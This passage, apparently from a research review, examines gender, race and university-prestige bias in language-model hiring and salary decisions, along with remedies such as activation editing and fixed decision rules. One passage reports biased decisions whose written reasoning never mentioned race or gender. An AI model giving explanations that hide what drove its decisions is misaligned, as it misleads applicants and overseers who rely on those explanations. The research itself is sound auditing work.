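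The table shows the change in salary from the female to the male versions, as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions. "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 ns | +1.03 | −0.19 ns | +1.49 |
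| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 ns | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 ns | +2.85 |

Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a man's name and pronouns raised it significantly in four. In those four, the name and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total gap. GPT-4o-mini's gap seems to come from the wording alone.

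Paying a "decisive" candidate more than an "empathetic" one isn't necessarily gender bias, because the words describe different traits. It would still disadvantage women if they or their referees tend to use words like "empathetic". The researchers wrote these phrases with the help of a language model and did not check them with human readers, so the contrast may be weaker in real résumés.

The pattern was different when the models wrote short recommendations for the same candidates. They described female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, but the difference mostly followed the wording of the résumé. Only one of 16 tests found that names and pronouns alone significantly changed the share of such words. In the lists of recommended jobs, male versions got slightly more managerial titles. A researcher looking only at the written recommendations could have concluded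 that names hardly mattered.

All five models are old or fairly small by the standards of late 2026, but the PNAS study tests newer ones. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, its six models recommended salaries that were 1.6 percent lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Antipov reports that the difference could reach about $186 in occupations with a large pay gap between men and women. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes another analysis, by researchers at Harvard and MIT, of 86,000 AI responses in which the same candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender.

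The salary results favour men, while recent screening tests tend to favour women, perhaps because the two tasks draw on different knowledge. A model that estimates pay may be reproducing what men and women earn, whereas deciding whom to interview is closer to the situations that anti-discrimination training is likely to cover. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

### Instructions, explanations and internal edits

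Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. It worked in the simple prompts that Karvonen and Marks began with and failed once they added company details. In the PNAS study, asking for gender neutrality changed very little. According to SMC España, asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, which is several times the original gap. In the salary study, the prompt gave the models the role of a senior HR expert with formal ethics or fairness training, and all five models' estimates still favoured men.

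In the PNAS study, supplying details of the candidate's education and experience made the résumés that the models wrote for men and women more alike, but the bias in scoring remained.

A model's explanations are not a dependable check either. In conditions where the decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Interview rates in that test were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates, yet the reasoning contained no reference to either attribute. Some of the 63 changes may have been noise, but noise would not produce a gap that large in one direction.

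Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Using a separate, artificial dataset, they averaged the activations for texts about White people and did the same for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that roughly corresponds to race. They found a gender direction the same way.

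For a single attribute, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here u has length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose White texts average 3 on this scale and Black texts average −1. The midpoint is then 1, so the edit moves every résumé to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation the same. The researchers applied the edit at every layer of the model and to every piece of the text.

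In the four edited open-weight models, gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a college, rather than a name, suggested the candidate's race. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

This edit is the most promising remedy in these studies, though MMLU doesn't measure how well a model screens applicants. The share of candidates accepted in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 percentage points, but a similar share could include different people. Running a test like Castleman's before and after the edit would show whether the model still picks the stronger candidate. Employers also can't make the edit themselves if they can only access a commercial model through its developer's servers.

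### What a clean result predicts

Following one model through several tasks shows how little one result can say about the next. GPT-4o-mini appears in four of the studies.

| Task | Study | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a phone screen | Gao and colleagues | Women advanced 1.85 points more often |
| Choice between two CVs | Rozado | Women chosen significantly more often |
| Salary, with gendered wording | Keita and colleagues | Male versions 1.0 to 1.2 percent higher |
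| Salary, wording held fixed | Keita and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Choice of the better candidate, one qualification apart | Castleman and colleagues | Correct 50 to 59 percent of the time |

Someone who had seen only the fourth row might have concluded that the model had no gender bias. The results of the two selection tasks agree, which suggests that results carry over better between similar tasks. The same goes for race. When chatbots choose whom to interview, most recent tests find either no clear gap or one in favour of Black candidates, so another such result on a similar task would not be surprising. The size of any gap is much harder to predict, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash results show.

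The difficulty of the test also matters. A model that ignores names when two candidates are nearly equal will probably ignore them when one is clearly better, but the reverse doesn't follow. Before relying on an audit, employers should check that it used their own prompt and included borderline candidates for the occupations they hire for.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models come closest to showing no race or gender bias. GPT-5 chose almost evenly between equally qualified candidates, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race or gender gap in the 14-model audit. But when the PNAS researchers signalled gender with names and asked for salary recommendations in occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models recommended less for women, and the sixth, GPT-5.4, leaned towards recommending more.

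## How much do current models care where someone studied?

The large name audits by Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues held education constant, so they can't measure how much models favor certain schools, and a model that always preferred Harvard graduates could pass either test.

Few experiments change only the university on an otherwise identical application, and none seems to cover the flagship models of late 2026. The existing evidence suggests that models respond to a handful of very famous universities. The effect is usually larger than that of the applicant's name, but much smaller than that of experience or achievements.

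### Credential swaps in ten kinds of decision

The highest figure for hiring comes from Basu and Chakraborty. With some help from language models, they wrote 3,000 short vignettes in ten areas: hiring, lending, healthcare, criminal justice, education, insurance, legal cases, content moderation, finance and customer service. Each vignette had two versions that differed in one supposedly irrelevant detail, and both ended with a forced choice, such as whether to recommend a candidate for an interview.

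The researchers changed three kinds of detail. Demographic swaps changed a name or another sign of identity, for example from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". Authority swaps changed a credential or the source of a claim, for example from "MIT" to "State University". Framing swaps reworded the same fact, so that "95% survived" became "5% died".

In February 2026, the researchers ran the test on 11 models. Averaged over the ten areas, authority swaps changed 5.8 percent of decisions, framing swaps 5.0 percent and demographic swaps 2.2 percent. In hiring, the rates were 10.9 percent for authority, 4.5 percent for framing and 2.7 percent for demographics. Only the authority rate in hiring was above the researchers' noise baseline of 5 percent, so by that measure hiring decisions depended on credentials but not on names. Demographic swaps changed less than 5 percent of decisions in each of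 the ten areas.

The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed for each model, across all ten areas.

| Model | Demographic swaps | Authority swaps | Framing swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
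| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Authority swaps changed more decisions than demographic swaps in 10 of the 11 models. GPT-oss-120b was the exception, although Basu and Chakraborty write that a model's weakest point was "never demographic".

The differences between models are less reliable. Most models judged 100 vignettes of each kind, so a single decision changes their results by one percentage point. If all 11 models were equally sensitive to credentials, chance would produce differences this large about one time in seven. The table is therefore weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 cares less about credentials than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

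### What the hiring figure rests on

The benchmark has 3,000 vignettes, but each model judged at most 300 of them in this test, or ten for each combination of area and swap. The 10.9 percent for hiring is 12 changed decisions out of about 110, with a 95 percent interval of 6.4 to 18.1 percent. The 2.7 percent for demographic swaps is three changed decisions, with an interval of 0.9 to 7.7 percent.

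Noise is unlikely to explain all 12 changes. If the true rate were 5 percent, 12 or more would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The evidence for a difference from demographic swaps is weaker. If both kinds of swap were equally likely to change a hiring decision, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3 percent of the time, and the researchers looked at ten areas, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a split by chance.

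Both calculations assume the 110 decisions are independent. The paper does not specify whether every model judged the same ten hiring vignettes. If so, two borderline candidates could account for all 12 changes. Ten decisions per model are also far too few to compare models on hiring, since a single change moves a model's rate by ten percentage points.

It is also unclear how many of the 12 changes involved a school. The authority category includes institutional affiliations, journal rankings and expert qualifications, so a hiring swap might have changed a former employer or a professional certificate instead. Basu and Chakraborty print a finance vignette in full but no hiring vignette with a credential swap. They use the change from MIT to "State University" as a general illustration of the method.

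The authority category is broad. In one version of the finance vignette, JP Morgan's top-rated analyst recommends a stock, and in the other "a retail investor blog" does. Many people would consider that difference relevant. Finance produced 24 of the 62 decisions that authority swaps changed, and without it the average rate falls from 5.8 to 3.9 percent, which is below the researchers' noise level. In education, where the models decided on admissions, authority swaps changed only one decision in about 110.

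A changed decision does not always have to favour the more prestigious credential, and the paper does not report how many changes went each way. The researchers used another language model to compare the reasons given before and after each change. In 24 percent of the authority cases, the two sets of reasons were equivalent even though the decisions differed, which suggests some of the changes were arbitrary.

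Basu and Chakraborty's invented cases may be too clear-cut to show how often demographic or authority details change a model's decisions. GPT-oss-120b changed 2 percent of its decisions after demographic swaps in those cases, but 11.7 percent in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. When Basu and Chakraborty built new vignettes from the records of criminal defendants, GPT-5.2 changed 7.5 percent of 200 decisions after demographic swaps and 14 percent of 50 after authority swaps.

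### The level of the degree

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of education more precisely, but they varied the degree level, not the school. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used by the freelance marketplace in their study. Having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points out of 10, while having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06 points. Names had no statistically significant effect on average.

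A candidate with the lower degree lost 0.06 points, while experience at a large company was worth 0.04 points and experience in the client's industry was worth 0.05. A candidate with no completed projects or reviews on the platform lost 1.2 points, 20 times as much as one with the lower degree. Reputation mattered mainly in the form of feedback from earlier clients.

The degree mattered slightly more for strong candidates. A bachelor's degree lowered an otherwise ideal candidate's score by nearly 0.10 points, but by only about 0.03 if the candidate also had too little experience.

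None of this shows whether the model prefers some universities to others. The one sample profile in the paper has a master's degree from INSA Lyon, a well-known French engineering school, and the researchers do not list the institution among the details they varied. If the bachelor's profiles named a less selective school, the 0.06 points would partly reflect prestige, and the effect of the degree alone would probably be even smaller.

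Hoffmann and colleagues also had the model rank three candidates side by side. Skills became by far the most important factor, and experience and platform reputation mattered much less. Names, education and the prestige of former employers mattered more. The researchers suggest that the model uses such details to break ties between similar candidates.

That explanation is plausible, but the published comparison can't establish it because it shows each factor's share of the total weight, which can grow when other factors shrink. For example, if the degree has a weight of 0.06 and all the weights add up to 6, its share is 1 percent. If the total falls to 3 and the degree's weight stays the same, its share doubles. The chart also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether women and candidates with Arabic names ranked higher or lower. The ranking prompt printed in the appendix is nearly identical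 to the scoring prompt and asks for a score for one profile, which is presumably a mistake.

A model's preferences may show only when it has to choose between people. Outside hiring, *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked models to play a professor who receives requests for papers, data or a CV. Every model agreed when only one person asked, whatever the person's country. When the models had to choose one of two people, they clearly preferred some countries over others. An employer who scores candidates one at a time might likewise miss a preference for certain schools that would affect a ranking.

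The findings also depend on occupation. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring test with freelancers who write search-optimised web content, female names lowered the average score significantly and Arabic names raised it slightly. Most freelancers in that field are women, whereas about 90 percent of the developers in the main test have male first names.

### Changing only the university

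The most detailed test of individual schools is a 2024 paper, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. The researchers asked four versions of ChatGPT to suggest an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google as a program manager. They varied the graduate's university, subject and pronouns, and whether the request came from the employee or the employer. Each version answered 98,800 prompts covering 49 universities, some fictional, and a control that named no university.

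The table shows the change in suggested salary, in dollars, when a university is named rather than omitted. The two averages are unweighted means of the published figures for individual schools.

| University | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | +8,090 | +7,475 | +7,636 | +5,198 |
| Average of Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Princeton | +6,914 | +6,513 | +5,758 | +4,937 |
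| University of California, Berkeley | +2,334 | +2,578 | +1,917 | +602 |
| Average of six HBCUs | −2,487 | −1,045 | +404 | −299 |
| Eastern Michigan University | −2,692 | −1,374 | −1,898 | −816 |

Iso and colleagues published no coefficients for Eastern Michigan or the other three lesser-known colleges. In the salary test, a Harvard graduate got $10,782 more than an Eastern Michigan graduate from the oldest model and $6,014 more from GPT-4o, so the gap shrank by more than 40 percent but did not close. The penalty for HBCUs had almost disappeared by 2024, while most of the bonus for the four elite universities remained.

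The bonus was also several times larger than the gender gap. When the employee asked, GPT-4o suggested $809 more for "he" than for "she". Across all four models, switching the pronouns changed the offer by an average of $1,060, or about 1 percent of the salary.

Much of the school effect seems to reflect fame rather than academic quality. Berkeley came fifth on average, with a bonus of only $1,858, compared with $4,927 for Princeton in fourth place. Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, brought a bonus of $1,397, slightly more than Northwestern. Listing Cambridge State University, a diploma mill that Louisiana shut down in 1998, also brought a bonus over listing no university, perhaps because the models confused it with Cambridge in England.

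The candidate's subject affected the offer more than their university did. The average offer for a computer science graduate was about $18,500 higher than for a history graduate. The gap between Harvard, whose graduates received the highest offers, and the online University of Phoenix, whose graduates received the lowest, was more than $10,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt also changed the project's required expertise to match the graduate's subject.

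These models are now old, and suggesting a salary is different from choosing whom to interview. A newer paper, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tests four models by having them score otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 10 in five areas, including the recruitment of research scientists. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or fairly old by late 2026.

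In the first experiment, candidates from MIT scored an average of 0.30 points higher than candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador across all five areas (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.42). The highest- and lowest-scoring of the three names differed by 0.09 points, which was not significant. Almost two thirds of the university gap was between MIT and the second-ranked institution, the University of Chile. The University of Chile and the National University of Colombia scored nearly the same, despite their different positions in international rankings.

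A second experiment separated the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country. It compared two prestigious universities, MIT and Mexico's UNAM, with two much less prestigious ones, Framingham State in Massachusetts and Guayaquil. In hiring, prestige added 0.16 points (interval 0.04 to 0.29), and being in the United States added 0.19 points (interval 0.06 to 0.31). Together these effects put an MIT graduate about 0.35 points ahead of a Guayaquil graduate. They also imply that a UNAM graduate scored no higher than a Framingham State graduate, despite UNAM's greater prestige.

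The data don't support the researchers' conclusion that prestige matters more than country. Averaged over all five areas, the prestige effect was 1.5 times the country effect, but the difference between the two equals the gap between UNAM and Framingham State, which was 0.06 points with an interval that includes zero. Prestige also mattered much more within the United States, where MIT beat Framingham State by 0.29 points, than within Latin America, where UNAM beat Guayaquil by only 0.08. As in the salary study, most of the prestige effect came from one very famous university.

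An effect of 0.35 points is roughly like adding one point to every third candidate's score, so it could easily decide whether someone near a cut-off gets an interview. It is also about ten times the largest average school effect that Iso and colleagues found in the best models they tested. However, the schools compared here differed much more, and the applications also named the university's city, so a preference for candidates from MIT might partly be a preference for someone who already lives in the United States. The hiring result comes from only six scenarios, all for research posts, where a university's reputation may matter more than in an ordinary office job.

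Country effects may not carry over to other tasks either. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to favour people from poorer countries when deciding who should receive research materials. Llama 3.1 8B favoured people from the Global North, a group of mostly wealthy countries, regardless of national income. The experiment did not vary the university, so its results concern only country and academic rank.

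In a third experiment, *Institutional Prestige* varied the journal in which the candidate had published. Replacing a little-known journal with *Nature* raised the average score by 1.94 points, far more than the 0.34 points gained by replacing Guayaquil with MIT. The *Nature* paper added 2.13 points for Guayaquil candidates and 1.75 for MIT candidates, though MIT candidates had less room to improve.

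### University affiliations in peer review and court

Tests outside hiring provide only indirect evidence, partly because they vary where someone works rather than where they studied. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review ten published scientific papers attributed to invented authors. They paired Harvard and Stanford with two little-known public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. With 402,500 responses, they could detect very small effects.

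A low-prestige affiliation reduced the quality score by 1.0 percent when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6 percent when it acted as a reviewer. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3 percent or less. The reduction in the editor role appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7 percent.

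The effect on decisions was less certain. Reviewers recommended rejection 7.2 percent of the time for low-prestige authors, compared with an average of 6.7 percent, a barely significant difference. Good published papers are rarely close to rejection, so Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker submissions. The same reasoning would apply to borderline job applicants.

Prestige also changed the effect of gender. The gap between women and men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones. An audit that gives every candidate the same school could miss a gender effect that appears only at certain schools. This is one study of one older model, but varying names and schools together would be a simple way to check for the same pattern in hiring.

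Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, found a small effect of a similar kind. An expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified about a defendant's mental state, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Changing the expert's university shifted the average rating by 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 0.4 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.6 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answer. In an earlier study of people, the shift was about 1.5 points.

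All four models leaned the same way as human jurors, but Liu ran each version of a single case only ten times per model. Ratings varied widely between runs, from 3 to 9. Even if their standard deviation were only one point, the difference between two averages of ten runs would have a standard error of 0.45 points. The results suggest that Yale influenced these models' ratings less than it influenced people's, but they can't establish that it influenced any one model's ratings.

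### Letting a fixed rule decide

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a way of making decisions less sensitive to credentials. They had the model extract a few facts from the vignette and enter them in a form. A short computer program, rather than the model, then made the decision by applying a fixed rule to the form.

The example comes from lending. The model records whether the applicant's credit is good, fair or poor, whether their employment is stable, and whether their debts are low, medium or high. The rule gives two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debts, and approves anyone with at least two points. Changing the applicant's name can affect the result only if it changes what the model records.

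The method reduced the share of changed decisions in seven of the nine models tested, and the median reduction was 49 percent. Kimi-K2.5's share fell from 5.5 percent to zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 5.3 percent to 0.2 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 1.3 percent. In hiring, none of the three kinds of swap changed any decisions, and the upper limit of the 95 percent interval was 1.1 percent.

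GPT-5.2 got worse, with the share of decisions that changed rising from 3.7 to 6.2 percent. The researchers think it extracted facts inconsistently, so the same applicant might have "good" credit in one version and "fair" credit in the other. The increase is uncertain because the first figure is based on only 11 changes in 300 decisions, while the second seems to come from about 1,500 decisions. But the model didn't improve as most others did.

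The method also seems to have created a problem in education. When the models made admissions decisions directly, authority swaps changed 0.9 percent of decisions and framing swaps changed none. With the form and the fixed rule, the rates were 12.2 and 16.3 percent. The two tests used different numbers of vignettes and slightly different sets of models, but the increase is probably too large to be due to chance. Grades and test scores are easy to copy into a form, but the models also had to judge how well the applicant fitted the programme.

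For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also rewrote the extraction instructions after finding out which entries had changed. They report a total reduction of 78 percent. Nearly all of that came from the fixed rule, since the rewrite only cut changed decisions from five in 300 to four.

These tests measured consistency, not the quality of the decisions, so a rule that rejected every applicant would also score zero. For hiring, the form asked for years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role. If the model can enter "strong" or "weak" under education, a famous university could still improve the entry, and that preference would then affect the rule's decision. Recording only the degree and subject would prevent this, but the employer would have to decide in advance that the university should not count.

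## Can a résumé reveal race or gender without a name?

A model can often work out a candidate's ethnicity or gender from a résumé with the name removed. A language, a club or a few hobbies can be enough. Researchers agree much less about whether models then treat the candidate differently.

### How ordinary details become proxies

A detail works as a proxy when one group lists it much more often than another. Morehouse College, like Spelman, indicates both race and gender, since nearly all Morehouse graduates are Black men. Clubs can also indicate gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives "women's chess club" as an example of a phrase that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down.

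Weaker clues add up. If the details are independent of one another, then

odds that the candidate is a man = odds before reading × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

where each r is how many times likelier men are than women to list that detail. Suppose half the applicants are men, and a résumé lists three hobbies that are each twice as common among men. The odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 percent. Deleting one of the hobbies only lowers it to 80 percent.

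A school's effect on a hiring decision can therefore be an indirect effect of race or gender. Deleting names from résumés would not remove that effect, and an audit that varies only the names would not detect it.

A proxy can also affect a hiring tool's output without the tool inferring the applicant's race or gender. Amazon's tool only had to learn that certain words were associated with fewer past hires, not that the applicant was a woman.

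### What models can infer

The most realistic evidence comes from 801 teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues obtained in Texas. They deleted names, titles and pronouns, as well as colleges, because attending an HBCU or a women's college could reveal an applicant's race or gender. A simple statistical model trained on half of the edited applications could still predict race and gender quite accurately in the other half. The researchers suggest that previous jobs and dialect may have provided clues.

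Researchers have to add résumé details one at a time to find out which ones matter. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one "neutral" résumé for each job, with small weaknesses so that scores could rise. They then added a section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies.

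This section had 40 versions, five for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and White ("Caucasian" in the study). In one version, a Chinese man speaks Mandarin, leads the hardware team in a robotics club, repairs electronics as a volunteer and builds computers. In another, an Indian woman speaks Tamil, performs classical dance, teaches it to girls and sews traditional outfits. Combining each version with each of the 100 original résumés produced 4,000 more, for a total of 4,100.

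The researchers measured recognition with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every member of a group and labels nobody else as a member. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The 32 professionals who tried the same task did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

Gemini 3 Flash inferred gender more reliably as résumés included more details. It scored 0.47 with only languages listed, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering also added and 0.98 once hobbies were included. For ethnicity, it scored about 0.97 with only languages listed and 0.13 with none of these details.

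When Tan and colleagues tested models, they always removed languages last, so only the human participants had to judge ethnicity from the other details alone. The model results therefore don't show whether deleting just the language line would hide a candidate's ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Short passages about community work, activities and interests suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or Indigenous Australian background.

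Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76 percent of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 percent across the models. Employers can delete a language field automatically, but these clues are spread through ordinary sentences, so removing them means cutting the whole passage.

A model that writes résumés can add its own clues to the applicant's gender. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 anonymous German job-seeker profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for résumés. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could still separate résumés written under men's names from those written under women's. Its AUC was 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini's résumés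 and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, where 0.5 is guessing. It could barely separate résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish names.

Much of the gender signal came from a few words for "specialist". The models tended to use the neutral *Fachkraft* for women and a gendered word such as *Fachmann* for men. The clean-up merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* separate. Merging all three would remove this clue, but probably not all the others. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which an ordinary screening model would not have. The result therefore doesn't show that such a model would detect the pattern.

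### Does the inference change the decision?

A model can recognise a group without treating it differently, and Leininger and colleagues warn against taking recognition as evidence of different treatment. The Singapore study tested for both in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In the head-to-head test, each model compared a résumé containing the added section with the neutral résumé for the same job. It saw the pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which counted as half a win. Résumés for all four ethnic groups won more than half the time, so the added section helped every group, and Chinese candidates gained the most.

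The table gives average win rates without explanations, weighted by the number of jobs in each category. The last column shows the number of versions whose school activity included a position of responsibility, such as captain, president or sergeant.

| Group suggested by the added section | Win rate against neutral résumé (%) | Versions with a position of responsibility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63 | 7 |
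| White | 60 | 3 |
| Malay | 59 | 0 |
| Indian | 58 | 1 |

The difference in leadership positions, shown in the last column, is a serious problem for the study. A recruiter might reasonably prefer the captain of a basketball team to an ordinary member of a sepak takraw team, whatever their ethnicity. The groups with more leadership positions also tended to win more often, so some of the apparent ethnic preference may be a preference for leadership. Tan and colleagues found a similar ordering of the groups across job types, but this doesn't remove the difference in leadership.

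A smaller test avoids this problem by adding only the language line to résumés for 98 of the jobs. The researchers gave these résumés to four models, and the Chinese version won most often in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. The number of languages alone doesn't explain the Chinese version's lead, since the White versions listed three and most Chinese versions only two. Mandarin might still be useful at work in Singapore, where about three quarters of residents are Chinese, even though none of the job descriptions asked for it. The test shows that the language line affected the decision, but ethnicity is only one possible reason.

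In the second test, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job. On average, Chinese men reached it most often and Malay women least often. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, although Indian and Malay women had ranked above the men in the head-to-head test. This measure is strict, because a candidate one point below the top counts as a failure. In most cases, a group's average score was within about 2 percent of the model's overall average.

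Asking the models to explain their answers did not reliably reduce bias. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test. But the gap narrowed in nine models and widened in nine in the first test, and narrowed in eight and widened in ten in the second. We would expect such a near-even split if explanations made no consistent difference, so the paper's warning that they "may amplify bias" has little support.

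Chen and Xiao found that a candidate's background had almost no effect on decisions. Candidates from minority backgrounds scored within 0.13 points of Anglo candidates on a 100-point scale, even though the models often recognised the background. Most models shortlisted everyone, so their yes-or-no decisions could not reveal a bias. The study also used only 20 underlying résumés, all of which met every mandatory requirement. It is good evidence against a large common effect on scores, but poor evidence about how models treat borderline candidates.

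The same researchers showed that a comparison test can create a false gap if it prohibits ties. Without ties, one comparison suggested that minority candidates were selected only 39 percent as often as Anglo ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers allowed ties, which seven of the nine models then declared at least 94 percent of the time. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with a filled-in extra section, even when it contained no ethnic clues, which probably explains why résumés from every group beat the neutral one in Singapore.

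When Gaebler and colleagues hid names, pronouns and other obvious clues in real applications, the ratios between groups' pass rates barely changed. The model may have inferred race and gender from what was left, but the groups may also have differed in their qualifications, so the result doesn't settle whether a résumé can reveal race or gender without a name.

Researchers could test whether a model's guesses about race or gender affect its hiring decisions by checking whether the gap between groups grows as the clues become easier to recognise. Chen and Xiao's three levels of clue would suit this test, with more borderline candidates. Researchers could also interfere with the model's internal representation of race and see whether the gap shrinks, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges as the clue.

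### Howard and Morehouse against Georgetown and Emory

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their information technology résumés and added one line stating active membership of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, DC, and the other two are in Atlanta. The researchers considered the four broadly comparable in academic standing.

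Four open-weight models decided whether to interview each candidate. The prompt included one of the four instructions against bias and Meta's company details, which had already produced gaps when names were the signal. The table averages the published results over the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured Black names or HBCU members.

| Model | Gap from names | Gap from colleges | Gap from colleges after internal edit |
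|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 | +7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | +7.6 | −1.0 |

All four models favoured the HBCU members under every instruction. The two models with the largest name gaps also had the largest college gaps, as one would expect if they were reacting to race in both cases. With about 220 decisions for each type of college under each instruction, a gap of 7.6 points is about 17 decisions, and a gap of 2.3 points is only about five.

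Prestige probably doesn't explain the preference for Howard. Georgetown and Emory usually rank well above it in US national rankings, so a model that rewarded prestige alone would have favoured them. By contrast, the best models tested by Iso and colleagues barely distinguished HBCUs from the Ivy League, but the prompt in that study had no company details.

The internal edit is the best evidence that race was involved. It removed most of the gap, even though its race and gender directions came from texts unrelated to these colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that this doesn't completely separate race from prestige, region or academic focus.

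The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, averaged over both types of college, from about 54 to 69 percent, and under one instruction the model now favoured Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points. Mistral's result is more convincing because the gap nearly vanished even though its acceptance rate, which fell from 58 to 51 percent, left many borderline decisions that a college could affect.

The experiment has no version without a college, so it can't show whether Howard and Morehouse helped candidates or Georgetown and Emory hurt them. Georgetown and Emory also may not have suggested a White candidate. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each candidate's group from 504 complete profiles, the models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates at least 98.5 percent of the time but White candidates only 8 percent of the time. For most White profiles, the models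 answered that they couldn't tell, even though the profiles included names. The college test may therefore compare Black candidates with candidates whose race isn't indicated.

### Separating prestige from group association

A cleaner experiment would vary a college's selectivity and its link to a group independently. Each résumé would appear in four versions: a selective HBCU, a less selective HBCU, and a predominantly White institution matched to each. If SH, LH, SW and LW are the average scores for these four versions, then

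prestige effect = ½[(SH + SW) − (LH + LW)]

group effect = ½[(SH + LH) − (SW + LW)]

interaction = (SH − LH) − (SW − LW)

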